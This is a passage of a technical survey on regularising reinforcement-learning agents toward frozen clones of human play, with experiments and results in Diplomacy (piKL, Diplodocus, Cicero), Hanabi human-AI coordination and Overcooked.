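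Researchers can reintroduce a partner during reinforcement learning. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model and froze one of them. During training on mathematics problems, a coin flip decided which copy wrote each word. The unfrozen copy earned a reward only if the joint solution was correct, so it had to write reasoning that the frozen copy could continue.

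On its own, the resulting model did about as well as an ordinarily trained one. When it took turns with the frozen copy, one line of reasoning at a time, it kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary model. Jiao and colleagues also tried explicitly penalising the model for moving away from the frozen copy, but this did not give the same combination of skill and compatibility. The partner was a copy of the original model, so the result does not show that people would find the reasoning easier to follow.

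## A fixed human reference in Diplomacy and a tournament with people

HumanDNVI-NPU's frozen proposals kept human moves available throughout its Diplomacy training, but the search could ignore them without penalty. Researchers at Meta then added a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen clone of human play. They first applied it in search alone, then in self-play, and finally entered the resulting agents in a tournament with people. They also retrained the earlier agents on the same network architecture, so their results show how much a fixed reference adds to starting from human play.

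### Search with a penalty

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search procedure called piKL. It extends hedge, an older method for finding approximate equilibria that does the same job as the regret matching in SearchBot and DORA. Hedge treats each turn of Diplomacy as a small game of its own. A cloned network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a value network trained on human games estimates the score each player can expect after any combination of them. Hedge then repeats three steps:

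1. Each player draws an action from its current policy.
2. Each player works out what every one of its own candidate actions would have earned against the actions the others drew, and updates that candidate's running average, $Q(a)$.
3. Each player recalculates its policy, giving more probability to actions with higher averages.

The rule for the third step, on repetition $t$, is

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}}\right),$$

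where $\kappa$ is a temperature that falls as the search goes on. While $\kappa$ is high, the policy spreads its choices widely, and as $\kappa$ falls, the policy concentrates on the best actions. After 512 repetitions, the agent draws its move from the average of all the policies along the way.

piKL adds one term for the reference policy $\tau$, which here is the clone:

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right).$$

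The logarithm is close to zero for an action that people nearly always take and strongly negative for one they almost never take, so the new term penalises unusual actions. At λ = 0 the term vanishes, leaving ordinary hedge. When λ is very large, the rewards hardly matter and the policy is almost exactly $\tau$. Between these extremes, as $\kappa$ falls to zero, the rule approaches $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the general solution for a penalised learner.

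Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so a λ that looks tiny can still have a strong effect. If people choose two actions equally often, and one raises the expected score by 0.05, the agent picks the better action 1.6 times as often as the other at λ = 0.1, about 150 times as often at λ = 0.01, and almost always at λ = 0.001. In the earlier matching game, where a match was worth 1 and the reference followed the human convention 95% of the time, the rival convention disappeared at a λ of about 0.156. If matching orders are worth only 0.1 more than mismatched ones, the threshold falls to about 0.016.

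Jacob and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the distance between the final policy and the reference has an upper limit proportional to 1/λ. For two-player zero-sum games, but not for seven-player Diplomacy, they also prove that the result is close to an equilibrium of the original game. No player can gain more than λ times $\log(1/\tau(a))$ by changing only their own policy, where $a$ is the least likely action under the reference $\tau$. If λ and $\tau(a)$ are both 0.001, the most a player could gain is about 0.007.

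### Strength and prediction together

Chess and Go programs already use a search of this kind. In AlphaGo's tree search, the bonus for moves that the policy network favours acts approximately as a KL penalty, and a larger weight on the bonus keeps the search closer to the network. Jacob and colleagues added a short search to two clones, one a version of Maia, a chess network, trained on games between players rated 1900–1999, and the other a network they trained on professional Go games. The table shows how often each system predicted the human move, and how well the clone with search scored against the clone alone, with draws counting as half a win.

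| Weight on the clone | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against clone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At a weight of 2, the search easily beat the clone and also predicted people's moves better. Strength and similarity to people began to conflict only at lower weights. Search probably improved prediction because people plan ahead and a clone without search does not. In chess, search improved prediction more for stronger players, and more in ten-minute games (1.7 percentage points) than in three-minute ones (0.8). Some of a clone's blunders are therefore mistakes people wouldn't make, and a reward can correct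 them without making the policy less human.

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues varied λ and compared each version of piKL with the clone it used as a reference. An agent as strong as its opponents would again score 14.3%.

| λ | One piKL agent among six clones | One clone among six piKL agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
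| 0 (hedge) | 46.5% | 1.5% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted the orders in 226 held-out human games as accurately as the clone and scored about 50% higher. At λ = 0.001, it was about six percentage points more accurate than hedge and scored about six points higher among clones. The difference in score was smaller among a mixed pool of programs, where piKL scored 32.9% and hedge 31.7% in separate tests, which is within the margin of error. The evidence that piKL predicts human play better than hedge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it wins more.

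Jacob and colleagues ran the same prediction test on two agents from the earlier reinforcement-learning experiments. DORA, which had no human data, predicted 29.1% of orders. HumanDNVI-NPU predicted only 37.8%, although it began as a clone and chose among the clone's proposals throughout its training games.

### Players of different types

With a single λ, the probability of an action falls exponentially with the reward it gives up. People are less regular, and may find many small improvements but occasionally miss a large one. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single value with a probability distribution over λ, a method they called distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. On each repetition of the search, every player draws a value of λ and acts according to the piKL policy for that value. Each value represents a type of player, who stays close to the clone if λ is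 high and mostly pursues reward if it is low.

A mixture of types makes large errors much more likely than a single λ does. Suppose half the players have a λ of 0.1 and half have 0.01, and the clone gives two actions equal probability. If one action is better by 0.05, the population chooses it about 81% of the time, as would a population with a single λ of 0.035. But if the difference is 0.3, the mixed population picks the worse action 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the single-λ population. An agent that modelled players with the single value would therefore assign almost no probability to such blunders.

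DiL-piKL also separates how the agent expects others to play from how it plays itself. In piKL one λ covered both, so changing it could only move the agent between cloning and equilibrium play. With two settings, a third kind of play becomes possible:

| λ for the population | λ for the agent's own move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Cloning |
| Very high | Very low | Best response to the clone |
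| Very low | Very low | Equilibrium play |

Bakhtin and colleagues chose a point between these extremes. In games, their agent assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, but it chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, an improvement of 0.001 in expected score multiplies the odds of an action by about 22,000, so the agent's own move is close to a best response. The search also assumes that the other players don't know the agent's type and expect an ordinary member of the population, as strangers in an anonymous game would.

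An agent set up like this can follow human conventions even with hardly any penalty on its own moves. Suppose that in the attack on Burgundy, people usually have the French army advance with German support. The high-λ types keep the prediction for Germany close to this habit, so an agent playing France expects support and advances because that order is more rewarding.

On the first turn, the agent uses higher λ values throughout and plays with λ at 0.01. This makes its openings more varied and closer to the ones people use.

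### The reference inside self-play

Up to this point, the penalty applied only while an agent was choosing a move. Bakhtin and colleagues next replaced regret matching with DiL-piKL in the self-play training loop they had developed for DORA, using the original clone as the reference, and named the combination RL-DiL-piKL. The proposal and value networks start as copies of networks trained on about 46,000 human games. On each turn, the players act according to the policy of a randomly chosen type, and the proposal network learns to predict the policy of a random type.

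The networks improve from round to round, but the reference policy and the distribution over λ stay fixed throughout training. Because half or more of the types can be strongly human-like, the training games continue to include positions that people reach.

The method produced two agents. Diplodocus-High trained with types of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with types of 0.0001 and 0.1. The names refer only to training, since both agents use the same settings in games.

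Bakhtin and colleagues found that using DiL-piKL during games greatly improved networks that had also trained with it, but did little or no better than hedge with networks trained only on human games. They attribute part of the benefit of this training to the value network. Some defensive positions in Diplomacy hold as long as the defenders give accurate orders. A value network whose estimates reflect the clone's mistakes will underrate such a position, while one trained on self-play without human data may have estimates that depend on players cooperating in ways that people don't. RL-DiL-piKL estimates values assuming human-like play with fewer blunders.

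### A human start without a reference

DNVI, the retrained version of HumanDNVI, has the same human start as Diplodocus but no fixed human reference, so comparing DNVI with Diplodocus shows what the reference adds. Comparing DNVI with DORA, which has neither, shows what the human start alone adds. BRBot, which trains among near-copies of the clone, also starts from human-trained networks.

The scores below come from games in which all seven players were drawn at random from a pool containing the agent being tested and other programs. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, and each score has a standard error of one percentage point.

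| Agent | Human data at the start | Human data during reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Yes | Frozen reference | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Yes | Frozen reference | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Yes | Frozen proposals | 20% |
| BRBot | Yes | Clones as partners | 18% |
| DNVI | Yes | None | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Yes | No reinforcement learning | 14% |
| DORA | No | None | 13% |

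DNVI's two-point lead over DORA is within the margin of error. HedgeBot, which searches with networks trained on human play and uses no reinforcement learning, scored 14%, so DNVI's self-play brought no measurable improvement over it in this pool. A similarly complex method with a frozen reference scored nearly twice as high.

The one other difference between DNVI and Diplodocus is that DNVI uses regret matching and Diplodocus uses a variant of hedge. This probably matters little, because the two methods scored 46.2% and 46.5% against six clones when Jacob and colleagues tested them without a penalty.

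The pool itself is a more serious concern. Five of its eight programs used DiL-piKL, and one of those had also trained with it, so Diplodocus played mostly with programs closely related to it. The others searched with human-trained networks or played best responses to the clone. A high score in this pool shows that an agent does well among programs derived from human data, which may share habits that people don't have. The pool may therefore exaggerate the advantage of Diplodocus over DNVI, though the gap of 13 or 14 points could be considerably exaggerated and still leave Diplodocus ahead.

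Several of the driving studies trained cars from random parameters with a frozen reference, but Bakhtin and colleagues report no such agent. It therefore remains unknown how much the human start contributes in Diplomacy once a reference is in place. Diplodocus did not need the double-oracle step that helped DORA find useful actions, so the human start may have mattered for exploration.

### Human-move prediction during training

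DNVI's low scores could mean that it had drifted away from human play or that it was weak. To tell these apart, Bakhtin and colleagues tracked during training how well each agent's proposal network predicted orders in about 630 held-out human games. They also measured each agent's score against six HedgeBots, with every agent using the same search during play so that only the trained networks differed.

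DNVI starts out predicting human moves as accurately as the clone, but its accuracy falls as self-play continues. DORA also diverges from human play during training and ends far less accurate than the clone. Diplodocus-High keeps its accuracy high while its score in games with HedgeBots rises substantially, and it does far better than DNVI and DORA on both measures.

Diplodocus-High became much stronger among human-like players and still predicted people well. DNVI became less accurate at predicting people and ended up weaker than Diplodocus-High, so its drift is hard to explain as a necessary result of better play. DNVI presumably lost useful human habits as well as errors, although overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which ones.

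Diplodocus-High's accuracy comes partly from its training. Half the time, its proposal network learns from a type with λ at 0.1, the value at which piKL had already matched the clone's accuracy. The measurement covers only the proposal network. In a real game, the agent chooses its move by a further search with λ at 0.0001, and those moves may match human moves less often.

### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then tested BRBot, DORA and the two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. They recruited the participants through Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Every game had one agent and six people. All players were anonymous, and participants knew that one player was a program but not which one. Participants received an hourly wage rather than prizes, which reduced the incentive to cheat by colluding.

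Each turn had a five-minute limit, and games ended at random after a certain point so nobody could plan for a known final turn. The contractor who ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The agents had trained for the intended schedule, so the error may have affected their results slightly.

The table lists DORA and the top six of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength and the country each player was assigned. The ± figures are standard errors.

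| Rank | Player | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Person | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Person | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Both Diplodocus agents averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games, and another scored 29% in a single game. Since the scores in each game add up to 100%, the people who played against Diplodocus-High averaged about 12%.

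The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. For example, the person in fifth place trailed Diplodocus-High by five points, and the standard error of that difference is also about five. The results also don't show that a frozen reference works better with people than BRBot's training among clones. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by four points, with a standard error of nearly six. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would have required roughly 800 games per agent instead of 50.

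DORA's lower score is harder to attribute to chance. It was 14 points below Diplodocus-High's, almost three times the standard error of the difference. DORA, which trained without human data, played Diplomacy with people at about the average level, but agents that used human data throughout training did much better.

DNVI did not take part, so the tournament provides no direct evidence of how an agent that uses human play only as a starting point performs with people. The evidence for adding a fixed human reference to that starting point comes from games between programs.

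### What the experts saw

Three Diplomacy experts also judged the agents without knowing which was which. Each expert reviewed seven games by every agent, one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games.

| | Strongest | Most human-like | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Expert 2 | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High |
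| Expert 3 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent every time, but they disagreed sharply about the individual agents. The first expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while the second called it very weak. The first least wanted to work with Diplodocus-High, but the second thought it was very good at cooperating. Some of this disagreement may be because the experts judged small, separate sets of games.

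Their comments help explain the scores. The first expert said that DORA offered sensible support orders but misjudged what people would do. In one game it repeatedly expected Russia not to attack, and it took no account of players' desire for revenge. The other two said it started too many conflicts. If the copies in DORA's self-play never held grudges, that would explain this behaviour, because the reward would not have taught it to avoid provoking people.

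BRBot had a different weakness. The first expert thought it signalled "hyperactively", offering cooperation to every other player at once, so its offers meant little. The third noted that it sometimes supported other players' moves into its own territory. The second thought it succeeded mainly when its neighbours made severe mistakes, which might be expected of an agent trained among clones that blunder.

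By contrast, the third expert said that both versions of Diplodocus used support orders to signal alliances in human ways and matched their partners' support. These comments are the most direct evidence that the agents had kept human conventions, since scores and prediction accuracy also measure many other things. The same expert found Diplodocus-High inflexible because it kept proposing an alliance after the other player had declined it.

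### Cicero and negotiation in words

In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, so an agent also has to use language that people understand and work out which plans they have agreed to. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with piKL planning to do this.

The reference policy in Cicero depends on the conversation as well as the board. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack. A behavioural clone could make such predictions on its own, but it may learn misleading associations between messages and moves. piKL also accounts for players' incentives, so it gives less weight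 to promises that a player has good reason to break.

Cicero then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a),$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected score against the predicted moves of the other players and λ is 0.003. If people would choose one action ten times as often as another, the less common action has to be worth about 0.007 more to be selected. Cicero uses larger values of λ to predict the other players, for the same reason as Diplodocus.

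Cicero's value network learned through self-play, again with a fixed reference. Simulating every conversation would have taken too much computation, so the training games contained no messages. The reference instead covered the joint actions of all seven players. Suppose that in half of human games France advances on Burgundy with German support, and in the other half Germany advances with French support. Separate policies for the two countries would each advance half the time, independently, so their orders would match in only half of all games. A joint reference gives all its probability to the two matching plans, so it preserves the coordination that human players reached by negotiating.

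The language model was trained only on text and human games, and reinforcement learning never changed it. Planning influenced the messages by choosing the moves they should propose, and filters removed many bad messages. The language games used a similar setup, in which the captioning model was frozen and reward training affected only which sentence to send.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who did not know a program was taking part. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The league included no version of Cicero without the human reference, so these results do not show how much the reference contributed. The reference was included because self-play had failed earlier in games without messages.

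### A language model trained on penalised search

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a human reference to train a large language model to play without messages. DipNet, the early clone of human play, generated games, and Xu and colleagues ran piKL on the positions with DipNet as the reference. The language model then learned to reproduce the penalised policy, choosing orders for one unit at a time. DipLLM outperformed Cicero in games without messages, and they estimate that it used about 1.5% as much training data.

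DipLLM's human influence comes from the policy it learns to copy, so it has no later stage of unpenalised self-play in which it could drift away from human play. Its success against other programs suggests that a model can learn strong play from penalised search without repeating the computationally intensive self-play used to train Cicero. That success doesn't show whether DipLLM also works well with people, because DipNet's errors help determine what it copies.

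## Hanabi and Overcooked: recorded conventions and play with people

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry, so an agent can score well by exploiting other players' mistakes. In Hanabi and Overcooked, all players share one score, so an agent that misunderstands its partners loses along with them. Researchers have also tested agents with human partners in both games.

### Hanabi and its hints

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build a stack for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and earn a point for every card they add, so a perfect score is 25. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own.

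On each turn, a player can play a card, discard a card or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points to every matching card in a partner's hand. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. If the team loses all three, the game ends, usually with a score of zero.

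The team has too few hints to identify every card in full, so experienced players read more into a hint than its literal content. Suppose that at the start of a game Ann tells Bob that one of his cards is red. If Bob can see no other red cards, his could be any of the ten, and only the three 1s can be played on the empty stack, so based on the literal hint alone, playing the card has a 70% chance of failing. But if both players use colour hints only for cards that are ready to play, Bob can play it safely. Another pair could use the same hint to mean "keep this card", and a player from one pair would then do badly with a player from the other.

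### The convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how far players go beyond the literal content of hints. For each card someone plays, they calculate the exact probability $\hat p_i$ that it fails, given only the hints and the visible cards. They then compare these probabilities with what happened:

$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat p_i - y_i\right),$$

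where $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. If Bob makes ten plays like the one above and one of them fails, the predicted failure rate is 70%, the actual rate is 10% and the gap is +60 percentage points.

With a fair shuffle and no outside information, the gap averages zero when a partner's choices convey only their literal content. A positive gap therefore shows that the choices conveyed something more. But the players may not have shared a convention, because a partner who tends to point at playable cards would also produce a positive gap.

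Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. People took similar risks with all three, choosing cards with a literal failure probability of 38–41%. With Outer, an agent that ignores how a person will interpret its hints, 34.4% of their plays failed. With the better of the two agents that reason about intent, only 14.4% failed. People seem to look for intentions in a partner's hints even when there are none. Two participants made over half of the human plays, but the contrast with Outer also appeared when the researchers compared games by the same person.

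### What clones of Hanabi players keep

Reinforcement learning can preserve a human convention only if the clone learned it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) tested this by measuring the convention gap in different situations for people, trained agents and clones.

Their agents came from off-belief learning, which trains a series of policies without human data. The level-1 agent learns to treat its partner's past actions as random choices, so that a hint conveys only its literal content. Each later agent interprets past actions as if the agent one level below had chosen them. The gap grows from +1.57 points at level 1 to +21.68 at level 5, the agent that relies most on conventions. For people it was +26.16. The gap does not measure skill, since level 5 averaged 24.16 points per game and people only 18.52.

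In common situations, people and the level-5 agent are similar. When players play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the gap is +40.9 for people and +40.3 for level 5. The main difference is in indirect reference, where a player hints about one card to get a teammate to play another. Suppose Bob knows that one of his cards is a 2, and Ann tells him that it is red although nobody has played a red 1. Bob may conclude that she wouldn't waste a hint token, so his newest card must be the missing red 1. Hanabi players call this a finesse. In the data, there were 193 times when people played a card that no hint had touched immediately after a colour hint about a different card. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

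Fukushima and Puphal then trained one clone on 1,700 human games and a control clone on the same amount of level-5 play. When each clone controlled both players, the human clone scored zero in every game and the control scored zero in 97.2% of games, so these results are little evidence of a problem specific to human data. To get usable measurements, they paired each clone with the level-5 agent for 500 games.

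| Card played | People | Level-5 agent | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint about it | about +52 | +56.8 | +59.9 |
| Any card, right after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, right after a number hint about another card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |

The clone kept the common convention that people and agents share, but it did far worse than people in the other three situations. When it played its newest card when no hint had touched it, the play failed 95.5% of the time. The clone had apparently learned that people sometimes make such plays, but not when they make them. These plays are rare, so a clone has few examples to learn from.

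Because the partner was the level-5 agent, we can't fully tell from this test whether the clone failed to learn the convention or applied it with the wrong partner. The level-5 agent hardly ever uses indirect reference, so a human expert who read its hints the way people do might also have played the wrong cards. The control clone did better with the same partner, with a gap of +2.6 on newest cards without a hint, but it had learned from that partner's own games.

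Training on more games might also preserve more conventions. The correlation between the control clone's pattern of gaps and that of its source rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. Fukushima and Puphal did not apply reinforcement learning to any of the clones, so their test covers only the starting point for later training.

### Removing the penalty after a cloned start

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, or AH2AC2, is a benchmark that scores Hanabi agents by how well they play with simulated people. These human proxies began as clones of 147,621 games from the website hanab.live, whose players follow a written set of conventions. The researchers then improved the clones through self-play with a KL penalty, minimising

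$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss and $\tau$ is the clone. Here λ runs from 0, which leaves only the reward, to 1, which leaves only imitation.

Reinforcement learning made the proxies much more reliable. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11–18% of their self-play games and the three-player clones in 66–76%. After training, every proxy scored zero in fewer than 0.4%. The two-player proxies' accuracy at predicting human moves fell only from 67% to 63%. The researchers checked one proxy game move by move and found that 88% of the moves followed human conventions.

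In a separate experiment, they trained eight two-player agents from the same clone with the same learning method, changing only λ. This isolates the effect of the penalty more cleanly than the Diplomacy experiments did. The table gives the results for six of the agents, and its last two columns count outcomes in 5,000 self-play games.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
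|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves, so training without a penalty cut its accuracy by more than half. The resulting agent still played well with copies of itself, scoring much more than the clone's self-play average of 19.53. The agent with λ at 0.01 also became a better player than the clone, but both agents did badly when paired with the clone they had started from.

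In the matching game, a clone that favours the human convention starts in its basin of attraction and needs no penalty to stay there. The result may have differed in Hanabi because the value network started from random parameters, and its early estimates may have pushed the policy out of the basin before they became accurate. The researchers similarly explain why every agent, even those with a strong penalty, moved away from the clone at first. HumanDNVI, the Diplomacy agent that started from human play, avoided this problem because its value network had also learned from human games.

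The clone's unreliability may have mattered too. A player who trusts a risky hint from an error-prone partner can lose a life, so ignoring the convention may score higher at first, even if both players would do better by following it consistently. Nobody has tested either explanation. The researchers report only one run for each λ. With a different group of settings, the unpenalised agents played poorly even with copies of themselves.

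### A clone as a training partner in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen, where they carry onions to a pot and deliver the finished soup for a joint reward. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they get stuck if they go in opposite directions.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a clone of human play as a training partner. The clone controlled one cook while a reinforcement learner controlled the other. Agents trained only through self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained with such a model. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people. The researchers also tested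 an agent that used a human model to plan its moves. It had an advantage only when it knew the exact model it was playing with, which suggests that small errors in the model can matter a great deal.

AH2AC2 includes a Hanabi version of this method, BR-BC ("best response to behavioural cloning"). The agent first trains with a copy of itself as its partner, then gradually switches to the clone. Using a clone trained on about 1,000 games, it averaged 19.41 points with the two-player proxies, although it predicted only 25% of human moves. The clone itself predicted 46% of human moves and averaged 2.12 points. An agent can therefore be a fairly good Hanabi partner for human-like players while choosing quite different moves from theirs.

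### A better model of human players

A clone is an imperfect training partner because it plays worse than many of the people it copies, and a learner can exploit its quirks. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, address both problems. They started with a clone of about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena, whose players averaged 15.88 points, and then took three steps:

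1. They used piKL, the penalised search from the Diplomacy work, to generate 250,000 games that were stronger than the clone's but still close to human play. Different values of λ represented players of different skill. A new network learned to imitate these games, which gave a better model of people.
2. They trained an agent to play well with this model, with a penalty for choosing moves that the original clone considered unlikely.
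3. During real games, they ran another penalised search on top of the trained agent to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

In the second step, the agent chooses its actions by the same rule as Cicero, with the original clone as the reference, λ at 0.1 and values measured in Hanabi points. If people would choose one action half the time and another once in a thousand times, the rare one has to be worth about 0.6 points more to be chosen instead. The search in the third step uses the trained agent as its reference, with λ at 2. With the same probabilities, the rare action would have to be worth more than 12 points more, so the search overrides the agent mostly to prevent disasters.

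Hu and colleagues tested the finished agent, piKL3, with 56 people of varying skill. Each person played one anonymous game with piKL3, one with a BR-BC agent and one with an expert human player. The table shows average scores and standard errors.

| Skill of the person tested | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (2 people) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 ± 7.1 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
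| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| Expert (14) | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |

The human experts were excellent partners for other experts but poor ones for beginners. Experts have learned conventions that beginners haven't, so an agent that copied experts perfectly could still be a bad partner for most people. Both agents had learned from players of mixed ability on a website, which probably helped them play with less experienced people.

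piKL3's overall lead over the human experts was 2.6 points, but the standard error of that difference is about two points. The difference between piKL3 and BR-BC is far too small to be meaningful. In a second test, experts played repeatedly with the two agents and knew which was which. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with BR-BC, and had perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games. The p-values for these differences were 0.097 and 0.058. The evidence that the extra steps help experts is suggestive, and the experiments can't show which of the steps was responsible.

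### Coordination without human data

Some researchers argue that an agent can learn to work with strangers without seeing any human play, because training can steer it away from arbitrary conventions and towards behaviour that any sensible partner could follow.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two agents from separate runs will usually pick different ones. Because nothing distinguishes the nine, two strangers who each choose among them match only one time in nine. The tenth lever is unique, so both players can identify it.

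Their method, Other-Play, finds such solutions by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, it can swap the colours separately for each player. A convention that gives red hints a special meaning then fails in training. Conventions about the newest or oldest card survive, since swapping colours doesn't affect them.

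Other-Play assumes that the partner reasons in the same way. If people always pull the lever nearest the door, an Other-Play agent that pulls the tenth lever earns nothing. Even so, in preliminary tests with people reported in the 2020 paper, Other-Play agents averaged higher Hanabi scores than the best self-play agents of the time.

Other-Play agents coordinate well with one another. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 22 versions of the method in Yokai, another cooperative game. The versions differed in their technical details. They discarded 11 that scored too low in self-play and tested the other 11 together. Agents from different versions scored 4.85, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. The study did not include people.

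More recently, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that, with a large enough reward for entropy, idealised policy gradient reaches the same policy from every starting point. Their proof covers policies with a separate entry for every situation. In Hanabi, neural network agents trained in separate runs with a fairly large entropy reward played with each other almost as well as with copies of themselves, beating all earlier methods on this test. In Yokai, however, an entropy reward large enough to make every run agree led to extremely poor play.

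Agreement of this kind can also mean giving up the benefits of a human convention. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both pick the first or both pick the second, lose 2 if one picks the first and the other picks the second, and earn 1 if either picks the third. Without other information, the third action is the sensible choice. But if people always pick the first, an agent that knows this can pick it too and earn 2 instead of 1.

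Off-belief learning's results on AH2AC2 are the strongest evidence for doing without human data in Hanabi. The table gives average scores with the human proxies, as published with the benchmark in 2025.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-BC with the full collection | Over 100,000 for two players, 46,000 for three | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
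| BR-BC | About 1,000 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Cloned start with a KL penalty | About 1,000 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone | About 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Off-belief learning beat every method given only a small number of human games. BR-BC did better still when its clone had learned from the full collection, so human data helped when there was enough of it. But that clone learned from the same games as the proxies and may share some of their quirks, which would exaggerate BR-BC's advantage.

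The method that produced the proxies, a cloned start with a KL penalty, scored only 12.8 when the clone had learned from about 1,000 games. Keeping a learner close to a clone is much less useful when the clone is poor. The benchmark also includes the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 9.9 with two players and 14.6 with three when given a description of the human conventions. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, and much stronger models have appeared since.

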